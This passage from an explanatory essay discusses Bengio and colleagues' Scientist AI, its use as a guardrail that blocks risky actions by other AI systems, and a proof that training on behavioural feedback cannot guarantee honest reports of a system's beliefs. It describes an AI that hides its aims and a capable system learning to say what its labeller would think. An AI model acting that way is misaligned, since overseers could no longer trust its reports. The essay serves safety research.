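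The design also treats every hidden statement as either true or false, and Bengio and colleagues limit their claims about accuracy to statements that have a definite truth value. "Ruth wants the clinic to stay open" may be neither true nor false if she has hardly thought about it. A probability of 50% could then mean either that the evidence is balanced or that she has no settled wish.

A probability may still be enough to act on. Bengio and colleagues want to use the Predictor as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's actions when they are too likely to cause harm. Suppose that system says it only wants to tidy up some files. The guardrail doesn't have to establish whether this is true. If the evidence suggests it may be hiding its aims, that possibility should raise the estimated risk, and even a small chance of serious harm could justify blocking the action.

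### Honest answers and true ones

The Predictor's answers may also fail to reflect what it has learned. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI system to report what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on a system's behaviour can't guarantee this, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

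Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives what the speaker considers most probable. A football referee judging an offside relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If he repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he thinks someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He is honest too, but his answer is wrong because his beliefs about the world are wrong. They prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers coincide for a speaker who is capable enough and has enough information to work out the truth.

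This suggests that developers could produce an honest system by rewarding true answers, but they can reward only what they judge to be true. Suppose they train a system to say whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's labels. It could learn to report whether the code is correct or what the engineer would think. If all his labels are right during training, both strategies do equally well, and they give different answers only when the code contains an error too subtle for him to notice. Training might therefore produce either kind of system. If he makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, saying what he would think gets more reward, and Friedl and colleagues prove that every sufficiently capable system will do that.

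Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI. Ward also co-wrote the formal Scientist AI paper, in which Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved the problem. Their design requires the system to put its reasoning into explicit statements that help explain the data. Developers can then ask the system about those statements directly. Bengio and colleagues accept that the system might still have beliefs that no such statement expresses.

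For a goal like Ruth's, the comparable danger is that the Predictor, when asked whether she wants the clinic open, might give the probability that people would say she does. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that only the ideal reasoner's probabilities satisfy perfectly, which would rule this out in theory. But no record in the dataset directly shows what Ruth wants, so the Predictor would have to rely on its prior and on what it has learned about the word "wants" to tell her wish from what people would say about it.

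The distinction between honesty and truthfulness also applies to human speakers. Like the referees, a shopper who says she chose her stockings for the knit can be honest but wrong, and making her more honest wouldn't correct her mistake.

The impossibility proof applies to people only by analogy. Adults teach children to talk about their feelings partly by correcting them, and can judge those feelings only from the outside. A child might therefore learn to say what adults will accept instead of what she feels. But the proof concerns training that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable systems, and nobody has shown that children learn this way. The proof also shows only that dishonesty is possible, so it isn't evidence that any particular speaker is dishonest.

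Listeners such as Nora's neighbour also have to take a speaker's goals as they are, whereas developers try to shape a system so that it answers honestly even when honesty brings no reward. Friedl and colleagues contrast their problem with the design of auctions. If the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, people do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This can reveal something they would otherwise keep to themselves, but only because the winner gets the object. Nobody could use such an auction to find out why Ruth wrote her post.

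### From requirements to a working system

Bengio and colleagues specify what the dataset must look like but give no finished algorithm for producing it. Software that produces it would have to work out who is speaking in each text, whether a sentence makes a claim, and what the claim is. In Ruth's post, "I" has to become "Ruth", and the wish needs a date because she may change her mind. Bengio and colleagues expect some errors and leave testing the process to future work.

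LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing the system. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars for it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests for a working version, such as inspecting the Explainer's proposals and asking pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a claim or about someone making it. For example, researchers could ask how likely Ruth is to want the clinic to stay open, and how likely she is to say she does. If a system gave both answers the same probability for every politician, it probably wouldn't be separating what politicians want from what they say. Different probabilities would be encouraging, but they wouldn't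 show that the system had the right probability for what Ruth wants.
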